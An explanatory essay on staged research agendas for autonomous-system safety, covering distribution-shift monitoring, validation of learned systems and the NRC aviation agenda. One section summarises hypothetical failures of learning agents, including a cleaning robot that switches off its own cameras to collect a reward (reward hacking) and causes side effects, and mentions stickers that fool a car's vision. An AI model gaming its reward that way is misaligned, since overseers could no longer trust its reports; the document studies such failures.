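# How research agendas for the safety of autonomous systems are staged by difficulty

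## Why safety researchers sort their problems into stages

Researchers who work on the safety of driverless cars, inspection robots and unmanned aircraft keep lists of unsolved problems. Several of these lists are staged agendas, which group the problems in order of difficulty and propose a different action for each group. The problems range from those a company could settle while building a product to those for which nobody has a working method, including a few that may have no solution. A problem's stage can affect who works on it, who pays for the work, and what a manufacturer can honestly tell a regulator before it is solved.

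### Automatic and autonomous machines

People tell an autonomous system what to achieve, and the system decides how. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) adds that the system operates with little human intervention, in surroundings too complex and changeable for anyone to foresee every situation. The surroundings matter most in this definition. A robot in a closed cell on an assembly line may be fairly intelligent and run all day without human intervention, but the paper classes it as automated because its owners control everything that enters the cell and so can predict all its behaviour, including its decisions. Intelligence isn't a criterion, so even a quite simple machine could count as autonomous if it had to make its own decisions in a busy street.

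Other writers draw the line between automation and autonomy elsewhere. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) calls the trains of London's Docklands Light Railway autonomous, although their closed track has much in common with the closed cell. The trains run under computer control, a signalling system keeps them apart, and the public cannot easily reach the tracks. *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (National Research Council, 2014) compares advanced automation with advanced autonomy on 17 characteristics and finds none that clearly separates them. For instance, advanced automation "sometimes" learns from feedback, and advanced autonomy "usually" does. The report therefore sets no boundary and refers to "increasingly autonomous" systems, a range that starts from the ordinary autopilot.

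The Safety of Autonomous Systems Working Group (SASWG), part of a British professional network called the Safety-Critical Systems Club, rejected the distinction as not useful. *The State of Solutions for Autonomous Systems Safety* (Alexander, Ashmore and Banks, 2018), written on the group's behalf, says the group cares about any system for which a convincing safety argument is currently hard to make. The group's later guidance (Safety Critical Systems Club, 2022) still left "autonomous" undefined, on the ground that people can usually recognise a case when they see one. This is sensible for a working group that wants to avoid long arguments over words. The factory robot is still worth keeping in mind, though, because the loss of control over a machine's surroundings, which moves it from one category to the other, is also much of what makes its safety hard to argue.

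### The vocabulary of assurance

Safety assurance means producing justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck et al., 2026) describes a project on drones that inspect underground mines, where satellite positioning is unavailable. The engineers listed the hazards, including collision and explosion, and derived safety requirements from them. They then used laboratory experiments and a simulated mine to study whether a drone that had lost its signal could retrace its path and land.

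Such work usually produces a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. Safety cases are central to these rules, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer has to show that its driving system poses no unreasonable risk. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and trials on real roads.

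Verification means checking that a system meets its requirements, and validation means checking that the requirements are the right ones. Suppose a car must stop at least ten feet from any pedestrian it detects. Engineers verify the car by checking that it stops in time. They validate the rule by asking whether ten feet is enough, and whether the rule does enough to protect pedestrians the car fails to detect.

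The operational design domain is the set of conditions (place, weather, speed, traffic) for which engineers design a system. One example is major highways in daylight. The term comes from the car industry, and the idea suits roads because they are fairly regular. Leahy and colleagues want a version for machines in homes, which vary in other ways.

Many autonomous systems depend on machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples. Alexander and colleagues explain the consequences using a hypothetical hospital system that reads a scan and gives one of three answers: take another image, start treatment, or all clear. Its developers train a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers, until its answers fit a large collection of past scans, and then they freeze it. This is offline learning, which ends before the system goes into use, so the same scan always produces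 the same answer. In online learning, the network would keep adjusting itself with every patient, and after some months it would differ slightly from the one the testers approved.

A frozen network can still fail when the conditions around it change. Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers used to build a learned system and the data it meets in use. Alexander and colleagues distinguish at least three kinds. In covariate shift, the inputs change, as when the hospital buys a scanner that produces darker images. In prior probability shift, the frequency of each correct answer changes, perhaps because doctors begin to refer healthier patients. In concept shift, the relation between input and answer changes. If new medical evidence led doctors to treat a condition they used to leave alone, the correct answer for the same scan would change from "all clear" to "treatment".

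### Why established methods fall short

Safety engineers normally start with a tolerable accident rate, work out how reliable the sensors, actuators and control system must be to achieve it, and check each part against its own written requirement. A neural network interrupts this procedure because nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like. Developers supply labelled pictures instead, and the requirement is only implicit in the pictures they choose. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, explain that engineers write safety requirements about objects such as people and vehicles, while the network processes pixels, and that how to map one onto the other remains an open problem.

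McDermid and colleagues trace the problem back to goals that nobody states in full. A person who agrees to drive from York to London fills in the details along the way. When a machine drives instead, its developers have to decide those details in advance or leave them to the machine, which lacks a human driver's understanding of the world.

The environment also makes safety harder to establish. Engineers often cannot verify a complicated system directly, so they verify a model of it inside a model of its environment, and they cannot model what they do not know about. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) points out that the environment may also change abruptly and may contain people who want the system to fail, which makes every step harder, from writing requirements to certification. A narrow operational design domain helps because the safety case has less to cover, but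 McDermid and colleagues think it unrealistic to assume that a system will always stay inside its domain, and there may be no human at hand to take over when it leaves.

Aircraft makers test flight software by running large sets of scripts, meant to cover the expected range of inputs, and judging the outputs. The National Research Council committee doubted that faster computers could make this method adequate, because the number of possible behaviours grows exponentially with the complexity of the system. For example, thirty yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is raining and whether the camera works, give 2^30 combinations, slightly more than a billion. Testing them all at one per second would take 34 years, and ten more conditions would multiply that time by 1,024.

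Engineers could instead test the cars on public roads and count accidents, but this would be slow and would expose the public to unverified machines. Leahy and colleagues give, as a sample target, fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. If accidents happen independently at a constant rate r, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). To rule out a rate of one per million hours with 95 per cent confidence, this chance must fall to 0.05, which takes about three million hours without an accident. A hundred cars driving day and night would need almost three and a half years.

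A fleet of a thousand vehicles could log the required hours in about four months, so the number of hours does not by itself rule out relying on mileage. Alexander and colleagues object that mileage is evidence only as a whole, and that nobody can connect parts of it to parts of the design. They hold that the entire record stops counting as evidence once the developers change the software. Most of the record would still be relevant after a trivial change, but the developers need an argument from the design to show that a change is trivial, and mileage does not supply one. Many of the miles will also have been uneventful, while the safety question is mostly about emergencies.

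The SASWG argues that one short driving test is enough to license a person because people apply what they have learned to new situations in a way that examiners can rely on. Neural networks generalise differently. Researchers can alter an image very slightly and make a network change its answer where no human would, so a machine's pass in the same test would be much weaker evidence of how it would drive on other streets.

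Researchers disagree about how much of established practice must be replaced. McDermid and colleagues hold that the old principles, such as searching for single points of failure, still apply to autonomous systems but need to be supplemented. Topcu and colleagues call for a major rethink and warn against merely adapting existing practices. There is less disagreement about standards. When it set the SASWG's terms of reference, the Safety Critical Systems Club (2018) stated that current practices and standards did not adequately address autonomous systems. Eight years later, Farrell and colleagues make much the same complaint about systems that adapt and learn in open environments.

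### What the sorting is for

These problems vary widely in difficulty. Comparing this month's scans with the training scans is mostly applied statistics. Guaranteeing the behaviour of a machine that rewrites itself in use is a different kind of task, and the same people are unlikely to do both. One purpose of a staged agenda is to divide the labour. The SASWG leaves its easiest problems largely to product developers and the regulators they negotiate with, and the rest to researchers.

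Funding is divided in a similar way, since companies rarely pay for ten years of basic research and research councils have little reason to pay for product development. Topcu and colleagues intended their findings to help government agencies build research programmes, but they offered a list without stages, so an agency using it still has to decide what to fund first.

The last purpose of staging is to be candid about what nobody can yet promise. Alexander and colleagues planned to mark some problems as intractable for now, so that developers would not waste effort on them. Regulators can then ask what has changed if a firm's safety case depends on solving one of these problems. The car industry lacked such restraint, and UN News noted that the 2026 rules arrived a decade after early predictions of widespread automated driving had failed to come true.

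Researchers have used four main criteria to assign problems to stages. Some sort by solvability, which means whether a solution exists and how close anyone is to one. The SASWG did this with its three "difficulty horizons", each a group of problems equally far from solution, with no date implied. Others sort by urgency, or how soon the lack of an answer will delay or endanger something that people want to build. The 2014 aviation committee combined urgency with difficulty. A third approach is to sort by expected date, assigning problems or deliverables to calendar horizons, which are spans of years such as 0 to 10. The fourth criterion is degree of autonomy, which depends on how much the machine does without a person and how open its surroundings are. For example, the vehicle rules on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, separate systems that assist a driver from those that let the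 driver disengage.

Different criteria can put the same problem at different stages. The safety of systems that keep learning in use belongs near the front if problems are sorted by urgency. The National Research Council committee put adaptive and nondeterministic systems among its most urgent and most difficult projects, though that category also includes programs that respond differently to identical inputs without learning. Sorted by solvability, the problem belongs at the back, because the SASWG put harmful behaviour in online learning among the problems that may have no solution. Farrell and colleagues give no date for online learning itself, but they place systems that verify themselves during operation, which would be a large part of any answer, 20 years or more away. Degree of autonomy doesn't give the problem a fixed place, since a steering aid with little autonomy can learn online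 from its driver, while a highly autonomous driverless taxi can run on a frozen network.

These placements could all be right. An agency that sorts by urgency would fund research on online learning immediately, while a manufacturer that sorts by solvability would keep online learning out of this year's product.

The main documents span twelve years. The National Research Council published *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* in 2014. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, appeared in June 2016 and catalogues ways learning systems go wrong. The SASWG's *The State of Solutions for Autonomous Systems Safety* followed in 2018. The fourth version of the group's guidance, the Safety Critical Systems Club's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4*, appeared in February 2024, and *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* appeared that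 November. The *Proceedings of the IEEE* accepted a later version of *Grand Challenges*, *Open-world verification* by Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, in January 2026. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* is dated 25 June 2026.

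## Sorting problems by whether they can be solved

The SASWG sorted its problems by how close anyone seemed to be to solving them. Alexander and colleagues presented the scheme at the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium in York on 6 February 2018. The group was new, and the paper is mostly a plan for the years ahead. Its members had seen other initiatives fail because they became too complex or too vague, and they adopted some working principles to avoid this. They would reason from particular examples, because they thought people usually solve special cases first and generalise later. They would also state what a safe system has to achieve and let developers work out how, as the aircraft software standard DO-178C does. They expected that nobody could yet meet some of these requirements, and they planned to say so openly, for instance by putting them in a separate part of the guidance.

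Alexander and colleagues sort research problems into three horizons by difficulty. Problems in the first, "close to solving", are beyond current practice but have a plausible path to a solution. Usually the techniques already exist, and people only have to agree on some details, or settle them by experiment, before applying them. The second horizon is "not clear how to solve", where many approaches compete and none is clearly ahead. The third is "not demonstrably solvable". Nobody has shown that these problems have a solution, and there are reasons to believe that they have none.

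### A system that reads scans

The paper's running example is the hospital scan reader. A patient's record calls for a scan, conventional software cleans up the image, and the frozen network outputs Re-Image, Treatment or All-Clear, which is added to the record. None of these outputs is safe by default. Treatment has unpleasant and possibly serious side effects, a wrong All-Clear leaves a sick patient untreated, and a needless Re-Image delays treatment or worries someone who is well. Alexander and colleagues chose a system that perceives very little and does very little, less than a realistic one would. If engineers cannot show that this system is safe, they have little chance of doing so for cars or robot surgeons.

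The main "close to solving" problem is checking that the scans a system receives in use resemble those its developers worked with. The two sets should be statistically indistinguishable, both image by image and as collections. If x is the scan and y is the correct answer, covariate shift changes P(x) but not P(y|x), the chance of each answer given the scan. Prior probability shift changes P(y) but not P(x|y), and concept shift changes P(y|x) but not P(x). In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) turn each check into a hypothesis test. The hospital takes one sample from before release and one from after, assumes both come from the same distribution, and raises an alarm if they differ by more than chance would explain.

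A calculation shows what such a check can and cannot reveal. Suppose that 10 per cent of patients need treatment, and that the network catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It will recommend treatment for 13.5 per cent of all patients. If doctors begin to refer healthier people and the share who need treatment halves, the figure drops to 9.25 per cent. The network performs as well as before on both groups, but just over half of its treatment recommendations are now wrong, up from a third.

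A bad scanner could produce the same figure. If 10 per cent of patients still need treatment, but darker images cut the share of them that the network catches from 90 to 47.5 per cent, the network again recommends treatment for 9.25 per cent of all patients. A hospital that watched only the network's answers could not tell a healthier set of patients from a network that misses most of the sick ones. Tasche (2023) describes a general form of this problem. Without limits on the kinds of shift that might have happened, nobody can work out the new mix of correct answers from unlabelled data, because many mixes fit the same inputs.

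*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) compares old and new scans by their image features as well as by the network's outputs. In one test with 250 mammography exams, a monitor that used only the outputs detected 25 per cent of scanner changes, while nearly all the monitors that used image features detected at least 80 per cent. To find the cause of an alarm, the researchers estimate how common each diagnosis is in the new scans, resample the old scans to match, and compare again. If the difference disappears, the patients have changed, and if it remains, the images have changed, perhaps along with the patients.

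This procedure does not test for concept shift, and no comparison of scans alone could detect it, because a new treatment policy leaves the scans unchanged. Dolin and colleagues' test for this case compares scans paired with their correct answers, so it needs those answers, which are often late, expensive or missing. Alexander and colleagues took their three kinds of shift from *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012). Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues call concept shift the hardest of the three, and they use "covariate shift" only for problems in which the input causes the answer. In diagnosis the disease causes the image, so under their definitions a scanner that changes how a disease looks produces concept shift.

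Alexander and colleagues hold that techniques exist to detect all three shifts, and that the open question is how to apply them adequately where safety is at stake. Whether the check still belongs among the nearly solved problems depends largely on what "adequately" requires. With enough scans, a test will detect differences too small to matter, and *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* confirms that detection depends heavily on sample size.

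An alarm may also have nothing to do with the network's accuracy. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) studied chest X-ray classifiers that reduce 1,024 internal features to 18 outputs, which leaves many ways to alter the features without altering any output. When they made six such alterations, a monitor on the features raised the alarm every time, while a monitor on the outputs never did. "Statistically indistinguishable" is therefore too strict a requirement if taken literally. Dolin and colleagues suggest a further test that raises the alarm only if accuracy falls by more than a chosen tolerance. A developer and a regulator could agree on a tolerance, so the placement seems right for this hospital, provided it has some correct answers to measure accuracy against.

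The paper lists human checking as another problem close to solution. A person reviews one diagnosis in every x, and the value of x is one of the details left to settle. Suppose the reviewer normally disagrees with the network on 5 per cent of scans, and the hospital wants to notice if this rises to 10 per cent. With the usual statistical settings (a 5 per cent false alarm rate and an 80 per cent chance of detection), the hospital needs about 150 reviewed scans. If the reviewer sees one scan in a hundred, collecting those reviews takes 15,000 patients, and about 750 more of them than usual receive a diagnosis the reviewer would dispute. Reviewing one in ten cuts that to about 75.

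The reviewer may be wrong, so Alexander and colleagues would add long-term studies that count, for example, how many patients return with symptoms after an All-Clear.

Another listed problem is keeping an "advisory" system advisory. A system only gives advice if its user has an independent way to check that advice and accident investigators don't automatically blame people for ignoring it. Developers can easily call a system advisory without meeting these conditions. Even when they are met, people may come to trust the system so much that they stop checking.

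### Data that deserves confidence

Shift checks compare new scans with old ones, so they are of little use if the old ones were a poor basis for approval. The main problem in the "not clear how to solve" horizon is setting adequate verification and validation standards for systems that learn offline. Alexander and colleagues say this requires independent testers with independent data, confidence in the data, and a way to avoid typical errors.

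One team builds the network, and another judges it on data that the first team has not used. This independent data is called "validation" data here, and the set the developers keep for themselves is called "test" data, although many machine learning engineers use the two names the other way round. Nobody has established how much independence is enough. If both teams draw on one hospital's archive, for example, their data reflect the same scanners, patients' habits and doctors' mistakes.

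*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. It closely resembles the running example. The developers locked it before the trial, and it has three possible outputs: disease detected, disease not detected, and insufficient image quality. An almost identical version had detected 97 per cent of cases in a laboratory study, where experts set the correct answers by looking at the same photographs as the program. For the trial, a separate reading centre set the answers from its own wider, three-dimensional photographs, taken by experienced photographers. The program detected 87.2 per cent of cases, about ten percentage points lower, although both studies used data it had not learned from. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the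 reading centre's better photographs and partly to a less selective choice of patients.

To gain confidence in the data, the hospital could use old records that include the first diagnosis and what eventually happened to the patient. An All-Clear followed by treatment a year later would count as a probable mistake. The records would also need to include difficult cases, such as images that the scanner or network connection had corrupted. Experts may struggle to say what the correct answer is for a corrupted image.

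Avoiding typical errors has a counterpart in ordinary software testing, where engineers deliberately provoke known faults such as arithmetic overflow. Neural networks have at least one well-known fault, which is that a tiny alteration to an image can change their answer. Developers can partly protect against this by adding altered images to the training data and using a larger network. Alexander and colleagues knew of no generally accepted list of such faults, with ways to detect and correct each one, even for modern neural networks alone.

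Three more problems belong to this horizon. Developers build networks with free software libraries such as TensorFlow, which were not written to the standards of safety-critical software and which engineers cannot easily isolate from the rest of the system. Car makers must ensure that a driver is ready to take over from the automation. Testers also lack a measure of how thoroughly they have tested a system and a threshold for how thorough is enough. Candidate measures include the proportion of a network's neurons that the tests activate and the size of the largest region of possible inputs that contains no test example.

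For the scan reader, the worst single failure is one unnecessary death. A vehicle full of passengers needs much higher confidence, and Alexander and colleagues doubt that statistics could provide it, because that would take so much data. In the IDx-DR trial, for example, which had 198 diseased participants, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate still ran from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent. The SASWG expected vehicles to need methods that analyse the network itself, but in 2018 these worked only for particular kinds of network.

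### Problems that may have no solution

Harmful behaviour in systems that learn online is the paper's main example of a problem that is not demonstrably solvable. Alexander and colleagues took their list of failures from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which illustrates them with an imaginary office cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because this lets it clean faster (a side effect). If it earns a reward for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own cameras (reward hacking). It might need more human supervision than anyone can provide, or try a wet mop on an electrical socket to find out what happens. It might also clean an office floor with the harsh chemicals that worked in a factory (distribution shift).

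A system that learns offline can also pick up some of these habits, but its engineers have a chance to find and fix them before release. A system that learns online can acquire new ones while it is in use.

Engineers might have a conventional program monitor the learner and overrule it when necessary. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot helicopter that climbs automatically whenever it gets too near the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. Alexander and colleagues see a trade-off in more open situations, where a monitor strict enough to guarantee safety may leave the learner too little freedom to be useful.

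The horizon includes three other problems. The first is threats that nobody has thought of. A safety argument can never cover them, and new technology tends to bring more. For instance, researchers had recently fooled a self-driving car's vision with small paper stickers on road signs. The second is that systems from different makers may be safe separately but dangerous together, as when simple trading programs set off a sudden crash in a financial market. A central authority could simulate every model of car on the road, but it would need to show that the simulation was realistic, keep up with each software update, and decide which maker had to change its car when two models clashed, without favouring whoever reached the market first. The third is new hardware. Safety engineers already struggle with multi-core processors, and chips modelled on the brain are far more complicated.

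### Matching each horizon with an action

The group planned a different approach for each horizon. For problems close to being solved, it would define the need as precisely as possible and direct developers to published methods. It would then leave developers to try the methods in new products and regulators to negotiate what they could accept.

Where no approach was clearly ahead, the group would again try to define the need, though it expected this to be very difficult. If it failed, it would describe the obstacles so that researchers could work on them. It would also catalogue any promising material. It judged that these problems needed the kind of applied research that Innovate UK, the British government's innovation agency, funds.

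For problems that might have no solution, the group would state unequivocally that they were not currently tractable and explain why. It would describe only in abstract terms what any solution would have to achieve. The work would depend on basic research, which in Britain is the responsibility of research councils such as the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council.

The scheme sorts problems mainly by how exactly someone can write down the requirement. "Alert the hospital if the scans change by more than this amount" could go into a contract. Nobody can yet write a similar sentence for "adequately independent data", and it is hard even to say what would count as evidence that a robot will never learn a harmful habit. An applied funder needs a definite target, so where nobody can set one yet, it makes sense to pay first for research into what prevents it.

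Alexander and colleagues list invalid solutions separately. Some seem sound in theory but fail in practice, such as proving a car safe by the miles it has driven. Others are useful but easy to oversell. Explanations of single decisions can help a developer or an accident investigator, but they cannot establish confidence in the whole system, because no person could read enough of them. If a fault causes one wrong decision in a million, an inspector reading one explanation a minute, eight hours each working day, would take about nine years on average to encounter it. A third group, which includes the proposal to approve machines with the kind of test that drivers, guide dogs or police dogs take, appeals to intuition but depends on assumptions that nobody can support.

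The group meant to publish each proposal with a rebuttal and to explain what the partly useful ones are good for. This list of proposals and rebuttals may be as valuable as the horizons. A developer with a product to sell has a strong motive to believe that a hard problem is already solved, and a list of open problems does little to correct that belief.

### Distribution shift in two horizons

Distribution shift appears both among the problems that are close to being solved and among those that may have no solution. The two entries differ in almost everything that affects their difficulty. Alexander and colleagues were aware of the overlap and describe some of the hardest problems as extensions of easier ones.

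The hospital accepts images only from approved scanners, which rules out most ways the network's inputs could change. The network is frozen, so the scans its developers used remain a fixed standard of comparison. If an alarm sounds, a radiologist can read the scans while engineers investigate. An online learner in an open environment has none of these advantages. It keeps learning from new data, so the standard of comparison shifts too, and a slow change may go unnoticed. It may also have to act before a person can help.

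The task is also different. Amodei and colleagues want a system that meets unfamiliar data to perform well often and to detect when it is performing badly. The hospital check covers only the second, for the system as a whole, with people to act on the result. This difference also explains an apparent conflict between the SASWG and its source. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered it impossible to deal with shifts in which both the inputs and their relation to the answer change. They were mainly concerned with keeping classifiers working through a shift, whereas the SASWG only asked the hospital to notice one.

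Mathematicians have shown that whether a problem can be solved may depend sharply on the setting. A detector that checks scans image by image must learn from ordinary examples alone to recognise an input that does not belong with them. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that this is impossible unless certain conditions hold. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that it can be impossible even if ordinary and foreign inputs never overlap. Any finite set of examples fits infinitely many boundaries between the two, with no basis for choosing one.

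They then add the assumption that every foreign input lies more than a known distance τ from every ordinary one, which makes the problem solvable. The detector accepts an input if it lies within τ of an example it has seen, and rejects it otherwise. It never accepts a foreign input, because none is that close to an ordinary example, and it wrongly rejects fewer ordinary inputs as the examples accumulate. If the ordinary inputs also fit within a region of known size, engineers can calculate in advance how many examples will be enough.

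A hospital that controls its scanners has some grounds for assuming such a gap, at least for gross errors such as a picture of the wrong organ, but the same assumption would be a guess for a car in a city. Whether anyone can detect unfamiliar inputs therefore depends on the setting, and an agenda that places the question in one horizon without naming a setting will be wrong about some systems.

What people do with an output also affects how hard it is to show that a system is safe. In the running example, the answer Treatment leads directly to treatment. A positive result from IDx-DR leads to an appointment with an eye specialist, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary visit but does not expose anyone to side effects. IDx-DR therefore needs a much less demanding safety case, even though the two networks do similar work. A developer who faces a problem from a distant horizon can sometimes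 turn it into an easier one by limiting the inputs, freezing the network or adding a human step.

The group's own principle of concentrating on specific tasks and environments supports the same conclusion, though not all of the group's headings follow it. For example, "providing confidence in new types of hardware" doesn't specify a task or environment.

### Objections to the scheme

Alexander and colleagues say they sort problems by "apparent" difficulty, so the placements are the judgement of one group at one time. They give no scores, and the University of York's record of the paper lists it as not refereed. Some placements don't fit the paper's own tests. They describe the lack of trustworthy software libraries as a problem of the marketplace more than of technology. A careful company could write such a library if someone paid for it, so by solvability the problem belongs among the nearly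 solved ones. They place new hardware among the problems that may be unsolvable, but the only reason they give is that it is more complicated than hardware that already causes trouble.

The problem of unforeseen threats is correctly classed as unsolvable, since nobody can list threats that no one has imagined. But bridges and ordinary aircraft have the same problem, and people use them every day, so a system can be safe enough without a complete solution.

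The paper partly answers this objection. It offers the horizons as one of many possible divisions, uses "not demonstrably solvable" rather than the stronger "unsolvable", and promises to justify each verdict so that others can dispute it. The terms of reference in *Autonomous Systems Safety Working Group* (Alexander, 2018) opened membership to anyone interested and called for new guidance every year, which gave outsiders a regular chance to object. These are good safeguards for a working list, but they would not be enough if a funder treated the list as a measurement.

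A second objection, which the authors concede, is that solving only the nearly solved problems achieves little. They think it would probably not allow anyone to deploy "anything of note" safely, whereas solving the problems with no clear approach would make a range of useful systems possible. A safety case needs all its parts, so a hospital with excellent shift alarms still cannot use a network that nobody has properly validated. A manager who sorts problems by solvability learns what is easy to do next, which may differ from what is delaying the product.

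IDx-DR suggests how a product can be approved while the general problem of validation remains unsolved. ACP's *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018) reported that the US Food and Drug Administration announced the device's approval on 11 April, two months after the York symposium. Its makers had no general standard for independent data or adequate testing, but they discussed target detection rates with the regulator beforehand, ran one trial with 900 people, and limited the approved use to adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of the eye disease. The developer and the regulator thus settled the question of validation for this device in this use. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* says the manufacturer later reported that over 1,000 clinics had the system.

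The label "not currently tractable" might also put people off useful work. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues described the same five failures as problems "ready for experimentation today", and proposed experiments such as a set of toy environments with many traps for careless learning agents. Twenty months later, the SASWG placed all five in its hardest horizon. Both descriptions can be correct, because a problem may be ready for experiments long before anyone can build a product on the results. Alexander and colleagues acknowledged the existing work on solutions, but found little of it compelling and judged none of it ready for general engineering use. They addressed the warning to developers, and in the same list they referred the problems to the research councils.

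But a funding committee can also read the warning, and may decide that the money would do more good elsewhere. The justification that the group promised to attach to each verdict matters most in this case. Writing only that online learning is unsafe would discourage everyone equally, but if the group explains that nobody can guarantee the behaviour of a learner that explores freely in an environment its designers do not control, researchers can see which conditions to relax. For example, they could let the robot helicopter explore freely as long as it stays high enough for someone to rescue it.

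## Sorting problems by urgency and difficulty in aviation

A committee of the US National Research Council spent about 18 months on *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014), a research agenda requested by NASA's aeronautics directorate. In *Testimony of Dr. John K. Lauber* (2015), one of the committee's two chairs told Congress that NASA wanted a national agenda that government, industry and universities could share, not one for NASA alone. Four years later, the SASWG advised developers to avoid its hardest problems, whereas the aviation committee had treated its own hardest problems as the most urgent.

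The committee first identified 14 barriers to autonomy: eight technical, four regulatory, and two described simply as legal and social issues. For instance, nobody had an adequate way to test software that adapts, and unmanned aircraft had little access to ordinary airspace. The committee then looked for research that would remove these barriers.

### How the committee chose its projects

Experts briefed the committee members, who then discussed the briefings. Each member listed the research they considered most important, and the committee combined the lists, sorted them and debated them until everyone agreed on eight projects. Writing the lists separately was sensible because it stops the first confident speaker from setting everyone's priorities. However, the lists were not fully independent, since all the members had attended the same briefings.

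The National Research Council committee considered three other ways to rank the projects. The first used the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a common description of decision making. A better camera helps a machine observe, and a better planning program helps it decide, but most of the projects would improve several parts of the loop. Ranking by benefit failed for the same reason. The third way was to count the barriers each project addressed, but each addressed several, and advanced systems would eventually need the results of all eight projects.

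The committee chose difficulty and urgency because these criteria bear most directly on what a planner has to know: how far the state of the art must advance, how much time and money this will take, and when each result must be ready as more capable systems come to market. The choice fits the rest of the committee's reasoning, because if aviation needs all eight projects, ranking them by importance has little point, but someone still has to decide which to start first.

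The committee put four projects in the upper group: finding ways to predict and limit the behaviour of adaptive and nondeterministic systems; enabling aircraft to operate for long periods without continuous human oversight; modelling and simulation; and verification, validation and certification. The lower group covers nontraditional technologies (such as open-source software and consumer electronics), the roles of people and machines, how autonomy could improve safety and efficiency, and the trust of everyone with a stake in the system. The committee based the division on its "perception" of difficulty and urgency. It gave no scores and did not rank the projects within a group.

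In the oversight project, the committee wanted to know in which missions it would be acceptable for a person to check on an unmanned aircraft only occasionally. If the checks were 15 minutes apart, an aircraft flying at 100 knots would cover 25 nautical miles between them. If each check took a minute, one person could look after at most 15 aircraft, and only while none of them needed help. The committee also wanted aircraft that respond safely to their own failures, because the autopilots of the day switched themselves off when certain faults occurred and left the pilot with a sudden emergency.

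Simulation could replace some test flights because a computer can run millions of scenarios quickly, but engineers need evidence that the simulator is accurate. They check computer models of airflow against wind tunnel results, and those results against real flights. The committee called for a similar way to validate simulations of autonomous systems.

### Bounding the behaviour of systems that adapt

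The project on adaptive and nondeterministic systems deals with two properties of software that undermine ordinary testing. A conventional flight program always gives the same output for the same input in the same state, so engineers need to run each test only once. A nondeterministic program may give a different output next time, so passing a test once doesn't show that it will pass again. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million would take about three million runs of one test without a failure, by the same arithmetic as for accident-free driving.

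Adaptation is worse, because no number of runs before release can settle the matter for a program that goes on changing in use.

The committee therefore asked for methods to "characterize and bound" behaviour over a system's complete life cycle. Bounding behaviour means showing that it stays within limits, even if nobody can predict it exactly. An engineer might not be able to predict how an adaptive autopilot will respond to a particular gust after a year in service, but still prove that it will never bank the aircraft more than 30 degrees.

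Part of the work is mathematical. Designers often assume that a system is linear (twice the gust produces twice the response) and that disturbances follow a normal distribution, the bell curve. The committee thought these simplifications often fail to capture how complex systems behave. The choice of distribution can greatly change the estimated odds of rare events. Under a normal distribution, a gust at least five standard deviations above the average turns up about once in 3.5 million measurements. Under a Laplace distribution, which has the same average and spread but fatter tails, it turns up about once in 2,400. A designer who assumed a normal distribution when gusts actually followed a Laplace distribution would underestimate how often such gusts occur by a factor of nearly 1,500.

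Researchers would also have to define what counts as good behaviour. The committee asked for measures of stability, robustness to uncertainty, and resilience to unanticipated events, along with tools for making trade-offs among them. It wanted these to work at every scale, from basic flight control to air traffic management, and it also wanted ways to test more than inputs and outputs.

The last task is to work out which interventions by pilots and controllers keep aircraft safe, and how a machine could take them over. Engineers need to know this before they remove the pilot. Pilots and controllers limit the behaviour of today's automation, often without this being a written part of their job. For example, a pilot notices that the autopilot is doing something odd and disconnects it. I find this task the most practical on the list because researchers can begin it with existing aircraft and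 crews.

### Two criteria and two groups

The committee sorted projects into two groups by urgency and difficulty. The upper group contains projects that are both urgent and difficult, and the lower group contains the rest, which the committee describes as "less urgent and/or less difficult". The lower group can therefore include three kinds of project that a funder should treat differently. An easy project that is urgent deserves money this year, though probably not much. A difficult project that can wait may need a small team working for a long time, and an easy one that can wait needs nothing yet.

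The committee's project on safety and efficiency includes a study of archived accident records to find cases in which a more autonomous system would have helped. This task looks both easy and urgent, because the records already exist and the findings would help engineers decide what to build. The project on the roles of people and machines looks hard. The committee describes integrating pilots, remote operators, controllers and intelligent machines as "perhaps the most daunting" problem of its kind that aviation will face. If that is right, the project belongs in the lower group only if it is less urgent, but the committee also says that problems between people and automation keep appearing in accidents.

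The nontraditional technologies are harder to sort. Small unmanned aircraft flying over large farms carry little risk, so the committee suggests starting with them. But the project on these technologies can't finish until the certification project has produced standards.

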